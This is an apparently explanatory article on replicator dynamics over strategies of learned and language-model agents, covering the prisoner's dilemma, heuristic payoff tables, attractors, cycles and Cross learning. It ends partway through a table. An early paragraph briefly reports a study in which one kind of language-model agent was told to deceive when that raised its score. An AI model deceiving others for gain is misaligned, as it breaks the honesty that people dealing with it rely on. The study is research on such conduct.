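# Replicator Dynamics over the Strategies of Learned Agents and What They Show about Cooperation and Defection

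## From a payoff table between learned agents to a changing population

Replicator dynamics is a mathematical model of how the mix of strategies in a population changes when those that earn more become more common. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 to study biological evolution. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have also applied it to artificial agents, including learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training or a language model rather than hand-written rules.

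A researcher lets several agents play each other many times, averages what each earned against each opponent, and puts the averages in a table. The replicator equation then uses the table to predict which kinds of agent would spread if users kept copying the ones that earn well. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, played six language models against each other in every combination and reported both the average payoffs and the payoffs after the replicator equation had shifted the population towards the better earners. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, started from equal shares of three kinds of language-model agent. One kind was told only to maximise its score, another to do so without deceiving anyone, and the third to deceive when that would raise its score.

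### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

Against a cooperator, a player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Yet if both players defect, they earn 1 each, whereas they would earn 3 each if both cooperated.

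The exact numbers matter less than their order. With T for the temptation to defect, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the sucker's payoff, the game needs T > R > P > S. When the same two players meet repeatedly, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add the usual second condition, 2R > T + S, which ensures that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Here, two rounds of mutual cooperation bring each player 6, while exploiting once and being exploited once brings each player 5.

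The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma, a game in which all players do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect, whether temptation or fear. In the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues include, the first player's reason is fear. With a cooperative partner, the first player earns 10 by cooperating and only 6 by defecting, so has no temptation to defect. But the second player always earns more by defecting, and a first player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. A first player who foresees this defects too and earns 4.

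### Whole policies as single choices

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma fits in a table with four cells, but a repeated game needs a much larger table because a player can make each move depend on everything that has happened so far. A complete plan for only ten rounds must specify a move for each of 349,525 possible histories, so there are 2^349,525 such plans. Games in which agents move around a map and gather things are larger still.

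Researchers therefore pick a handful of complete ways of playing, called meta-strategies, and treat each as one choice. A meta-strategy may be a trained neural network, a language model under a certain prompt, or a style of play. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of poker, where a player might be "aggressive", "tight" or "passive". The meta-game is the game in which each player's only move is to choose a meta-strategy. The details of actual play affect it only through the payoffs.

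The meta-game is easier to analyze than the underlying game, but Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) stress in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that it is a model of that game and usually covers only a small part of what players could do in it. A strategy left out of the table cannot spread, however well it would have done. The meta-game also need not have the same structure as the game the agents are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma of many rounds, agents can punish and forgive, so a cooperative policy may earn more than an aggressive one even though defection dominates in each round.

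### Building the table

When each match has two players, the payoff table is a square matrix. Each row is a player's meta-strategy, each column is the opponent's, and each entry is the row player's average payoff. The entries have some sampling error because the researcher can run only a limited number of matches.

The running example is a payoff table from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT-4o wrote the strategies in response to a plain default prompt that asked for an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. The strategies then played 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma matches against each other, with no random errors in the moves. Each entry in the table is a mean payoff per round.

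| Payoff to the row player | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aggressive strategy earns | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| A cooperative strategy earns | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| A neutral strategy earns | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Cooperative and neutral strategies earn almost the full 3 points of mutual cooperation from one another. When an aggressive strategy meets a cooperative one, both earn less, with 2.09 for the aggressive strategy and 1.55 for the cooperative one. Aggression is the best reply only to another aggressive strategy, where it earns 1.81 and either alternative earns 1.55. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defection is the best reply to every strategy.

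Larger groups need a different layout, because a full table for six players and three meta-strategies has 3⁶ = 729 cells. If the players are interchangeable, most of these cells are redundant, since a player's payoff depends on how many of the others use each strategy, not on which ones do. Walsh and colleagues (2002), who were studying pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents, introduced the heuristic payoff table to remove this redundancy. It has one row for each possible split of the players among the strategies (five aggressive and one cooperative, for example), and each row holds the average payoff to every strategy present. Six players and three strategies need 28 rows. In general, *n* players and *S* strategies need (*n* + *S* − 1)! / (*n*! (*S* − 1)!) rows, so twenty players with three strategies need 231 rows instead of about 3.5 billion cells.

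The three-player public goods game from Tewolde and colleagues is small enough to show in full. Its two meta-strategies are "always cooperate" and "always defect".

| Cooperators | Defectors | Payoff to a cooperator | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 1.0 |

The rows describe particular groups. A population is a much larger pool from which groups form at random, and its state is a list of population shares $x_1, \dots, x_S$, the fractions that use each meta-strategy. To get from rows to the expected payoff of strategy $j$ in such a pool, suppose that one player uses $j$ and draw the other $n-1$ players at random. Wellman and colleagues give the result:

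$$u_j(x)=\sum_{k:\,N_{kj}>0}\frac{(n-1)!}{m_1!\,m_2!\cdots m_S!}\;x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots x_S^{m_S}\;U_{kj}$$

The sum runs over every row $k$ in which at least one player uses $j$. $N_{kj}$ is the number of players who do, and $U_{kj}$ is their payoff. The numbers $m_1, \dots, m_S$ count the other players in that row, so they equal the row's head-counts minus one user of $j$. The product of shares is the chance of drawing those others in one order, and the fraction in front, a multinomial coefficient, is the number of possible orders.

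If half the population cooperates in the public goods game, a cooperator meets two cooperators with probability 1/4, one cooperator and one defector with probability 1/2, and two defectors with probability 1/4. Its expected payoff is 1.5/4 + 1.0/2 + 0.5/4 = 1.0. A defector's expected payoff is 2.0/4 + 1.5/2 + 1.0/4 = 1.5.

A second formula, used by Tuyls and colleagues, is only approximate for small groups. They draw all $n$ players at random, weight each row by its probability, and divide by $1-(1-x_j)^n$, the chance that the group contains at least one user of $j$. This averages over groups instead of players, so a group of three cooperators counts once even though three players earned its high payoff. In the half-and-half population, the formula gives a cooperator about 0.86 and a defector about 1.64, which puts the advantage of defecting at 0.79 instead of the correct 0.5. The error shrinks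 as groups grow, but the first formula is the better choice for a table of three or four players.

For two players, the first formula reduces to the sum of the entries in a strategy's row, each multiplied by the population share of the opponent in that column.

### The replicator equation

The replicator equation gives the rate of change of each share:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\bigl(u_i(x)-\bar{u}(x)\bigr),\qquad \bar{u}(x)=\sum_j x_j\,u_j(x)$$

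Here $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which strategy $i$'s share of the population, $x_i$, changes, $u_i(x)$ is the strategy's expected payoff in the present population, and $\bar{u}(x)$ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. The factor $x_i$ appears because strategies spread by copying, and a strategy with more users has more agents to copy it from. A share of zero therefore stays at zero. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, since only differences from the average matter. Doubling every payoff doubles the speed of change without altering the path.

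To compute a path, researchers move in small jumps. Wellman and colleagues write the step as

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i\,\bigl[\,1+\alpha\,(u_i(x)-\bar{u}(x))\,\bigr]$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that the researcher chooses. Small steps follow the equation closely. A large one makes the arithmetic easier to see, so take $\alpha = 1$ and start the running example with a third of the population in each attitude.

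The aggressive attitude earns (1.81 + 2.09 + 2.26) / 3 = 2.053. The cooperative attitude earns (1.55 + 3.00 + 2.99) / 3 = 2.513, and the neutral one (1.55 + 2.99 + 2.99) / 3 = 2.510. The population average is 2.359.

| Attitude | Share now | Expected payoff | Payoff minus average | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.333 | 2.053 | −0.306 | 0.231 |
| Cooperative | 0.333 | 2.513 | +0.154 | 0.385 |
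| Neutral | 0.333 | 2.510 | +0.151 | 0.384 |

The share of aggressive agents falls by about ten percentage points in the first step. In the second step it falls to 13 percent, a larger proportional drop than the first. Cooperative and neutral agents now meet each other more often, which raises the population's average payoff to 2.53, while the aggressive agents' payoff has barely changed.

When the players have different roles, as in the trust game, each role needs its own population and its own payoff table. The equation is the same, except that a strategy's payoff in one population depends on the current shares of strategies in the other population.

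### Where the flow leads

The replicator equation gives the direction and speed of change, together called the flow, for every possible mix of strategy shares. A rest point is a mix where the flow is zero, which happens when all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. A population with only one strategy is always a rest point because there is no other strategy to copy.

The running example has five rest points. Three are the uniform populations. The fourth has 78 percent aggressive and 22 percent cooperative agents, and both types earn 1.87. The fifth has 74 percent aggressive and 26 percent neutral agents, and both types earn 1.93. No rest point contains all three attitudes, because cooperative agents, when present, earn slightly more than neutral ones.

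The population would not return to most of these rest points after a small disturbance. An attractor is a rest point, or a set of mixes, to which it does return. The all-cooperative population is an attractor because a few aggressive newcomers earn about 2.09 where the residents earn about 3.00, so the newcomers die out. The all-aggressive population is also an attractor, since cooperative newcomers earn 1.55 among residents who earn 1.81. The two mixed rest points are unstable. Aggression takes over if a few aggressive agents are added and collapses if a few are removed.

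The basin of attraction of an attractor is the set of starting mixes from which the flow leads to it. In the running example, aggression always grows above 78 percent of the population and always shrinks below 74 percent. Between those shares, the outcome depends on the mix of cooperative and neutral agents in the rest of the population. If every possible mix counts equally, the all-aggressive basin covers roughly 6 percent of them. The basin is small, but a population that starts in it ends up earning 1.81 points per round instead of the 3.00 available.

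From equal shares, the aggressive share falls below 1 percent within about six units of the equation's time. Cooperative agents then displace neutral ones much more slowly, taking more than 500 further units to reach 99 percent of the population. The payoff difference that drives this second change is at most 0.01, a single unit in the last published digit. It is therefore safer to treat cooperation and neutrality as indistinguishable in this table than to conclude from the final shares that cooperation is better.

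The concept of Nash equilibrium from game theory helps to sort the rest points. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice or mix of choices. A single population is at a Nash equilibrium if no strategy would earn more against the current mix than the mix earns against itself. All five rest points in the running example are Nash equilibria, and two of them are mixed, meaning that two or more meta-strategies are in use. Not every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, however. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a population of pure cooperators is at rest, but the first defector to arrive would earn 5 while the cooperators earn 3.

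An evolutionarily stable strategy meets a stricter standard, because once common it must beat any small group of newcomers. Wellman and colleagues give a test with two parts. First, the resident strategy must earn at least as much against itself as the newcomer earns against it. Second, if those payoffs tie, the resident must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. The cooperative and aggressive attitudes each earn strictly more than any newcomer on the first part, so they pass without needing the second. Willis and colleagues call aggression evolutionarily stable under this prompt, since every other attitude does worse against the majority in a mostly aggressive population. The neutral attitude fails the test because it ties with cooperative at 2.99 on the first part, then earns only 2.99 against cooperative agents, who earn 3.00 among themselves.

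Every evolutionarily stable strategy is an attractor of the replicator equation, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. However, not every Nash equilibrium is stable, as the two ridge points show.

The outcome depends heavily on a few entries in the payoff table, as Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) showed by repeating the procedure with four newer models. Under the default prompt, aggression was no longer the best reply to aggression for any of them. With strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, an aggressive strategy earned 1.00 against an aggressive opponent, while a cooperative one earned 1.89. With such a table, the all-aggressive population is neither a Nash equilibrium nor an attractor. The ChatGPT-4o table is still useful for teaching because it produces both a good attractor and a bad one, but it doesn't show how current models play.

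### A population, or one learner?

The shares $x_1, \dots, x_S$ can also be read as the probabilities with which a single player picks each strategy. Wellman and colleagues use the equation this way to search for a Nash equilibrium. They start from some set of probabilities, update it until the values settle, and check how close the result is to an equilibrium. The arithmetic is the same, but the updates are steps in a search rather than changes in a population over time.

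When the replicator equation is read as describing a population, the strategies themselves do not learn. The ChatGPT-4o strategies are fixed programs, and only the number of copies of each one changes. An agent in training does change its behaviour, using a learning rule that draws only on its own past moves and rewards, and its opponent may be changing at the same time. What does an equation about population shares imply about the behaviour of a single learner?

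## What the replicator flow says in theory about cooperation and defection

This section describes how a population can change under the replicator equation, as background for comparing a population with a single learner. With only two strategies, a few lines of algebra cover every possible payoff table.

Let $x$ be the share of cooperators, so that defectors make up the remaining $1-x$. A cooperator earns $a$ against another cooperator and $b$ against a defector. A defector earns $c$ against a cooperator and $d$ against another defector. The expected payoffs are

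$$u_C = ax + b(1-x),\qquad u_D = cx + d(1-x)$$

The population's average payoff is $x\,u_C+(1-x)\,u_D$. Subtracting it from $u_C$ leaves $(1-x)(u_C-u_D)$, so the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)\bigl[(a-c)\,x-(d-b)(1-x)\bigr]$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is positive whenever both types are present, so it affects only the speed of change. The direction depends on the sign of the bracket, where $a-c$ is a player's gain from cooperating rather than defecting against a cooperator, and $d-b$ is the gain from defecting rather than cooperating against a defector. The signs of these two differences give four cases.

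| Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Where the flow leads |
|---|---|---|
| Defect ($a<c$) | Defect ($d>b$) | Everyone defects |
| Cooperate ($a>c$) | Cooperate ($d<b$) | Everyone cooperates |
| Cooperate ($a>c$) | Defect ($d>b$) | Either of these, depending on the start |
| Defect ($a<c$) | Cooperate ($d<b$) | A stable mix of both |

In the last two cases the bracket is zero at one mix, which is a rest point:

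$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}$$

### The four cases worked through

**Defection takes over.** In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, $a=3$, $b=0$, $c=5$ and $d=1$. The bracket equals $-(1+x)$, which is negative at every share, so cooperators always decline. The average payoff falls too, from 2.25 when half the population cooperates to 1 when nobody does, even though defectors always earn more than cooperators.

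Willis and colleagues also tried a prompt that made ChatGPT-4o criticise its strategies and then rewrite them. Against a cooperative opponent, a cooperative strategy then earned 2.99 and an aggressive one earned 2.57. Against an aggressive opponent, they earned 2.53 and 2.20 respectively. Cooperation earns more in both cases, by 0.42 and 0.33, so it spreads from any starting share above zero until it takes over the population.

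**The outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators.** In the running example, which uses the plain prompt, $a=3.00$, $b=1.55$, $c=2.09$ and $d=1.81$. A cooperative strategy earns 0.91 more than an aggressive one against a cooperative opponent, and 0.26 less against an aggressive opponent. If only these two attitudes are present, the threshold is 0.26/1.17 = 0.222, so cooperation grows from any share above 22.2 percent and dies out from any share below it. The threshold is low because a lone aggressor among cooperators loses 3.5 times as much by differing from its opponents as a lone cooperator among aggressors does.

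Repetition can lower the threshold much further. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, pairs a strategy that always defects with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches that last $m$ rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn $3m$ each. Against a defector, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of $m-1$, while the defector earns $m+4$. Two defectors earn $m$ each. So $a-c=2m-4$ and $d-b=1$, and for $m>2$ tit-for-tat spreads from any share above $1/(2m-3)$. The threshold is one third for matches averaging three rounds and about 6 percent for matches averaging ten.

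**Both coexist.** Chicken is a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers head towards each other and neither swerves. Take $a=3$, $b=1$, $c=4$ and $d=0$, numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The flow is

$$\dot{x}=x(1-x)(1-2x)$$

Cooperators increase when they make up less than half the population and decrease when they make up more, so the even mix is an attractor. No agent has to randomise, since half the agents can always cooperate while the other half always defect. At this mix both types earn 2, although everyone would earn 3 if all cooperated. The mix is an attractor only because both players come from the same population. Two learners, treated as two populations, would move away from it.

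Sigmund gives a version with money, called the snowdrift game. Two players each receive 40 dollars if at least one of them pays a 30-dollar fee, which they split if both are willing to pay. The share of contributors settles at 40 percent of the population, and everyone earns 16 dollars on average instead of the 25 they would earn if all contributed.

### The scale of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by a positive number $k$ changes only the speed of the flow. In the two-strategy formula, both differences in the bracket are multiplied by $k$, so $\dot{x}$ is too. The threshold stays the same because $k$ cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. The same holds for any number of strategies, since each term $u_i(x)-\bar{u}(x)$ is also multiplied by $k$.

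This matters when researchers choose between mean payoffs per round and total payoffs per match. In the running example, which uses means over 1,000 rounds, the aggressive attitude takes about six units of the equation's time to fall below 1 percent. With totals, it would take 0.006 units for the same agents. Researchers who compute the path in small steps would also have to make each step 1,000 times smaller. If they kept a step of 1, the first step would take the aggressive share far below zero.

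### Reading a triangle plot

Researchers usually draw a population with three strategies as a point in a triangle. At each corner, everyone uses the same strategy. Along an edge, one strategy is missing, and inside the triangle all three are present. A strategy's share is the point's distance from the edge opposite that strategy's corner, divided by the height of the triangle, so the centre represents equal shares. Curves with arrows show how the population's mix of strategies changes over time.

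The edges of the triangle are the easiest part to check, because each is a two-strategy game and the formula above applies. In the running example, the two mixed rest points lie on the edges that meet at the aggressive corner. A curve across the triangle joins these points and separates the two basins.

However, the flow along the edges does not always determine the flow inside. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors, in which each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third.

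### Cycles and their averages

Suppose that a tie has payoff 0, a win has payoff $w$ and a loss has payoff $-\ell$. On each edge of the triangle the winning strategy takes over, so the flow along the border leads from each corner to the next, and no corner is stable. The only rest point inside the triangle is at the centre.

To find out whether paths approach the centre, Sigmund follows the product of the three shares, $V=x_1x_2x_3$. It is largest at the centre, where it equals 1/27, and falls to zero at the edges. Its growth rate is the sum of the three shares' growth rates:

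$$\frac{\dot V}{V}=u_1+u_2+u_3-3\bar u=(w-\ell)\bigl[1-3(x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is zero at the centre and positive everywhere else. The direction therefore depends only on whether a win is worth more than a loss costs:

- If $w>\ell$, the population spirals inward and settles at equal shares.
- If $w=\ell$, the product never changes, and the population goes round the same closed loop forever.
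- If $w<\ell$, the population spirals outward towards the border.

Real payoff tables rarely have three equal wins and three equal losses. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives a general test. It first subtracts a constant from each column so that every strategy earns zero against itself, which leaves the flow unchanged. If the strategies still beat one another in a circle, the test compares the product of the three wins with the product of the sizes of the three losses. Paths go inward if the wins' product is larger, outward if the losses' product is larger, and round closed loops if the two are equal.

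Outward spirals are easy to misread in a simulation. The population stays near one corner for a long time, then moves quickly to the next and stays there even longer. If the simulation stops during one of these pauses, the almost uniform population will look like an attractor.

In a two-player game, the shares averaged over a closed loop equal the shares at the rest point in the middle. Dividing the replicator equation by $x_i$ shows that the logarithm of $x_i$ changes at rate $u_i-\bar u$. Over a complete loop, each share returns to its starting value, so its logarithm has no net change, and each strategy's average payoff must equal the average of $\bar u$. Because payoffs in a two-player game are weighted sums of the shares, all strategies earn the same at the time-averaged shares, which are therefore the rest point. In the symmetric game, each strategy averages one third of the population,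 even if the population is never at equal shares.

The average payoff over a loop also equals the payoff at the rest point. But this argument fails for games in larger groups, where payoffs depend on products of shares. It also fails for outward spirals. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the time averages of these spirals never settle in rock-paper-scissors.

Cooperation can be part of such a cycle if players can stay out of the game. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, describe a public goods game in which a "loner" takes a fixed payoff instead of joining. Loners earn more than defectors earn among themselves, but less than cooperators earn among themselves. Loners therefore spread among defectors, cooperators who find each other spread among loners, and defectors spread among cooperators. Cycles also appear among trained agents. Tuyls and colleagues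 analysed versions of the Go program AlphaGo and found that adding an unrelated program could produce a cycle.

### Neutral edges

If two strategies earn the same against each other and against themselves, both differences in the two-strategy formula are zero, and every mix of the two is a rest point. This happens whenever both strategies cooperate with each other throughout, because they behave identically, although they may respond differently to a defector.

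García and Traulsen illustrate this with tit-for-tat, "always cooperate" and "always defect". They use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and another round follows each one with probability 0.9, so matches last ten rounds on average. The payoffs per round are:

| Payoff to the row player | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate earns | 3 | 3 | 0 |
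| Tit-for-tat earns | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always defect earns | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of a fully cooperative population always cooperates and the rest plays tit-for-tat. Everyone earns 3. A few defectors entering this population would each earn $4q+1.3(1-q)$, which exceeds 3 when $q$ is above 63 percent. Defectors can therefore spread in one population and die out in another, even if the two populations had the same behaviour and payoffs before the defectors arrived.

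Defectors who can enter do not necessarily take over. For this table, the replicator equation for the share of tit-for-tat, $x_T$, simplifies to

$$\dot{x}_T=x_T\,x_D\,(1.8\,x_T-0.1)$$

where $x_D$ is the share of defectors. As long as defectors are present, tit-for-tat grows if it has more than 1/18 of the population, or 5.6 percent, and shrinks if it has less. Consider a population in which 80 percent always cooperate and 20 percent play tit-for-tat. A handful of defectors spreads to about 30 percent, mostly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat gains as its easy prey disappears from the defectors' diet, and the defectors then die out. About 69 percent of the population ends up playing tit-for-tat. With less than 5.6 percent tit-for-tat at the start, the same few defectors would have taken over completely.

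When there are no defectors, the replicator equation keeps a population where it is on the neutral edge. A finite population can still move along the edge by chance, and García and Traulsen found in simulations with 20 agents that the share playing "always cooperate" could drift high enough for defectors to return.

The cooperative and neutral attitudes in the running example also form a nearly neutral edge, since their payoffs differ by at most 0.01. This edge is much safer because aggressive newcomers earn 2.09 against cooperative agents and 2.26 against neutral ones, while the residents earn about 3 at every mix of the two. Willis and colleagues observed that both attitudes broadly follow tit-for-tat, so neither leaves the population open to invasion by a few aggressors.

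### Which rest points are equilibria and which attract

Hofbauer and Sigmund collect several results linking rest points to Nash equilibria, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Every Nash equilibrium of the payoff table is a rest point. A strict Nash equilibrium, against which every alternative earns strictly less, is also an attractor. If a population that contains every strategy settles at a rest point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some strategy would earn more than average near the point, and its growth would carry the population away.

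| Rest point | Nash equilibrium? | Attractor? |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate in the one-round prisoner's dilemma | No | No |
| All defect in the one-round prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes |
| Half cooperate in Chicken | Yes | Yes |
| Equal shares in rock-paper-scissors with $w\le\ell$ | Yes | No |
| Half always cooperate, half tit-for-tat in García and Traulsen's game | Yes | No |

The last mix is not an attractor because a population pushed along the neutral edge stays at its new mix instead of returning.

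Evolutionary stability also protects against newcomers who randomise among the strategies in the table. In a Chicken population that cooperates half the time, newcomers who cooperate 90 percent of the time earn 2 against the residents. The residents also earn 2 against each other, so the first part of the test is a tie. The residents earn 3.20 on average against the newcomers, who earn only 2.88 among themselves, so the even mix passes the second part. Sigmund notes that not every attractor is evolutionarily stable. Tit-for-tat fails the test in García and Traulsen's game because "always cooperate" ties with it on both parts.

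Because of cycles, Nash equilibria are a limited guide to long-run behavior. *Preference graphs* (2025) offers another guide for games in which each player has a separate population. Its graph has one node for every combination of pure strategies. An arrow connects each pair of combinations that differ in only one player's strategy and points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of nodes that are all reachable from one another, with no arrow leading out of the group. A strict Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is a sink equilibrium with one node.

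Where sink and Nash equilibria differ, the sink equilibria appear to predict the replicator's long-run behaviour. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves one such link by showing that if a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, the edges along that cycle together form an attractor. A population can therefore approach a predictable set of states without ever settling in one of them.

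### Longer action sequences and pure defection

Punishing a defector is difficult if the defector can find a new partner. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study this problem in a population where each agent has a fixed sequence of $m$ actions and repeats the last one forever. Two partners move through their sequences as long as their actions match. At the first mismatch, they collect that round's payoffs and return to round one.

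An agent with the sequence "defect, defect, cooperate" earns 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on with a partner who has the same sequence. A partner who defects in the third round earns 5 once but must then repeat the two rounds that pay 1. Its payoffs average 2.33 per round, less than the 3 it would earn by continuing to cooperate. Russell and colleagues call the opening defections a hazing period. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and patient players, a cooperative sequence needs at least two opening defections to be stable. Sequences of one or two actions are too short for this, so pure defection is the only pure Nash equilibrium. Sequences of three actions have two pure equilibria, and sequences of seven have 17.

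The main result concerns the basin of pure defection. Russell and colleagues compare pure defection with the "last-step cooperator", which defects $m-1$ times and then cooperates forever. Any other sequence cooperates somewhere in the first $m-1$ rounds. Both of these strategies defect at that point and trigger a restart, so they earn exactly the same against it. The ratio of their shares therefore depends only on how they do against themselves and each other. Pure defection gains on the last-step cooperator only if its share is more than $\varphi$ times as large, where

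$$\varphi=\frac{(R-P)(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{m-1})-(T-R)}{P}$$

$T$, $R$ and $P$ are the payoffs for temptation, reward and punishment, and the sucker's payoff is zero. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now.

A population that starts below this ratio stays below it, so it cannot end in pure defection. If all starting mixes are equally likely, the chance of starting above the ratio is $1/(1+\varphi)$ when $\varphi$ is positive. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\varphi$ approaches $2m-4$ and the chance approaches $1/(2m-3)$, the same expression as the tit-for-tat threshold above. In this limit, the basin of pure defection covers at most a third of starting mixes when $m=3$ and at most about 6 percent when $m=10$. Its share goes to zero as sequences grow longer and players become more patient.

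Cooperation depends on the agents' patience, $\gamma$, as well as the length of their action sequences. With sequences of three actions and $\gamma$ below 0.618, any population that starts with every sequence present ends up always defecting. Even with very long sequences, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.5 for any cooperative sequence to be stable.

A population that escapes pure defection may still not find the best form of cooperation. In simulations with seven actions and 100,000 starting points, the sequences with the largest basins had longer hazing periods than necessary. The basin of the best sequence shrank as sequences got longer, because more of the alternatives could exploit it by defecting partway through. Longer hazing can reduce payoffs substantially. At $\gamma=0.9$, partners who defect twice before cooperating earn the equivalent of 2.62 per round, compared with 1.77 for partners who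 defect nine times first.

The guarantee also weakens if relationships sometimes restart by accident. With a 10 percent chance of restarting after each matching round, the upper limit on pure defection's basin levels off at about 6 percent as $m$ grows and $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the chance is 50 percent or more, no cooperative sequence is stable.

### What the equation leaves open

A defection basin that covers 6 percent of possible mixes gives a 6 percent chance of ending in defection only if every starting mix is equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that in populations of agents. If most users begin with the same default agent, the population starts near one corner, and a small basin there could matter more than a large one elsewhere. For example, with ten actions and very patient players, a population of 95 percent pure defectors and 5 percent last-step cooperators ends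 in defection, whatever share of possible mixes the defection basin covers.

The replicator equation's unit of time has no fixed length in days or training runs. Hofbauer and Sigmund derive the equation from a copying rule in which an agent observes another at random and, if the other earns more, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The speed of change depends on how often agents make these comparisons, which the payoff table does not specify. With two strategies, any smooth copying rule that favours the better earner gives the same direction of change and the same threshold. With three or more, the choice of rule can also change the path, so a population that starts near the boundary between two basins may end up in a different place under a different rule.

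The outcome also depends on which strategies the researcher puts in the table. Russell and colleagues' model would contain no stable cooperation if its sequences stopped at two actions. Leaving strategies out can also make cooperation look too common. When García and Traulsen expanded their set of three strategies to include every other one that reacts only to the opponent's last move, their simulations with random copying produced modestly less cooperation.

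## When theory lets one learner stand in for a population

A path of shares from the replicator equation can describe three quite different processes.

Operators may compare their agents' results and copy the ones that earn well, as in the flows described so far.

A single learner can also follow such a path if it has a fixed set of policies and changes how often it picks each one, as a bidding program might do with three ready-made bidding styles.

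Finally, training can change the policies themselves. After a training step adjusts a neural network's weights, the network may play a strategy that has no row in the payoff table.

The theorems in this section apply to a learner that chooses from a fixed set of policies. They treat $x_i$ as the probability of choosing policy $i$ and $u_i$ as what that policy earns, so policy $i$ has to stay the same while $x_i$ changes. Training breaks this condition because it changes the policies themselves, and mixing the old policies does not fix the problem. In García and Traulsen's repeated game, tit-for-tat earns 0.9 per round against a defector and 3 against another tit-for-tat player. Suppose a learner can choose only "always cooperate" or "always defect". To earn 0.9 against a defector, it must defect throughout 90 percent of its matches, but it then earns only 1.47 against tit-for-tat. No mixture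 of the two policies earns both 0.9 and 3, so a model limited to those mixtures cannot represent a network that discovers tit-for-tat in training.

A researcher can still stop the training, save the networks and measure a new table. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes such a table as a game made of checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different moments in training. A researcher can use the table to predict what happens when checkpoints are copied or chosen among, but not what the next training step will do.

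### Cross learning and the replicator equation

Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved the original link between learning and the replicator equation. Their proof concerns a simple rule called Cross learning, which works directly on the probabilities $x_i$ of picking each action. After the learner picks action $j$ and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, it makes these changes:

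$$x_j \leftarrow x_j+\alpha r(1-x_j),\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i-\alpha r x_i\quad\text{for every other action } i$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The chosen action gains as much probability as the others lose, so the total stays at 1. Any positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, even if another action would have earned a higher reward. The learner doesn't need to know anything about the game, its opponent or the rewards it missed.

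To find the expected change in $x_i$, let $u_i$ be the average reward from action $i$ against the opponent's current behaviour. With probability $x_i$ the learner picks $i$, and $x_i$ then rises by $\alpha u_i(1-x_i)$ on average. With probability $x_j$ it picks some other action $j$, and $x_i$ falls by $\alpha u_j x_i$ on average. Adding these up gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x_i]=\alpha x_i u_i(1-x_i)-\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha x_j u_j x_i=\alpha x_i\Bigl(u_i-\sum_j x_j u_j\Bigr)$$

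The last sum includes $j=i$ and equals the learner's average reward. Apart from the factor $\alpha$, the result is the replicator equation.

Dividing the payoffs of the one-round prisoner's dilemma by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. If the learner and its opponent each cooperate half the time, the four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| Learner | Opponent | Reward | Change in the learner's probability of cooperating |
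|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.6 | +0.30α |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0.0 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1.0 | −0.50α |
| Defects | Defects | 0.2 | −0.10α |

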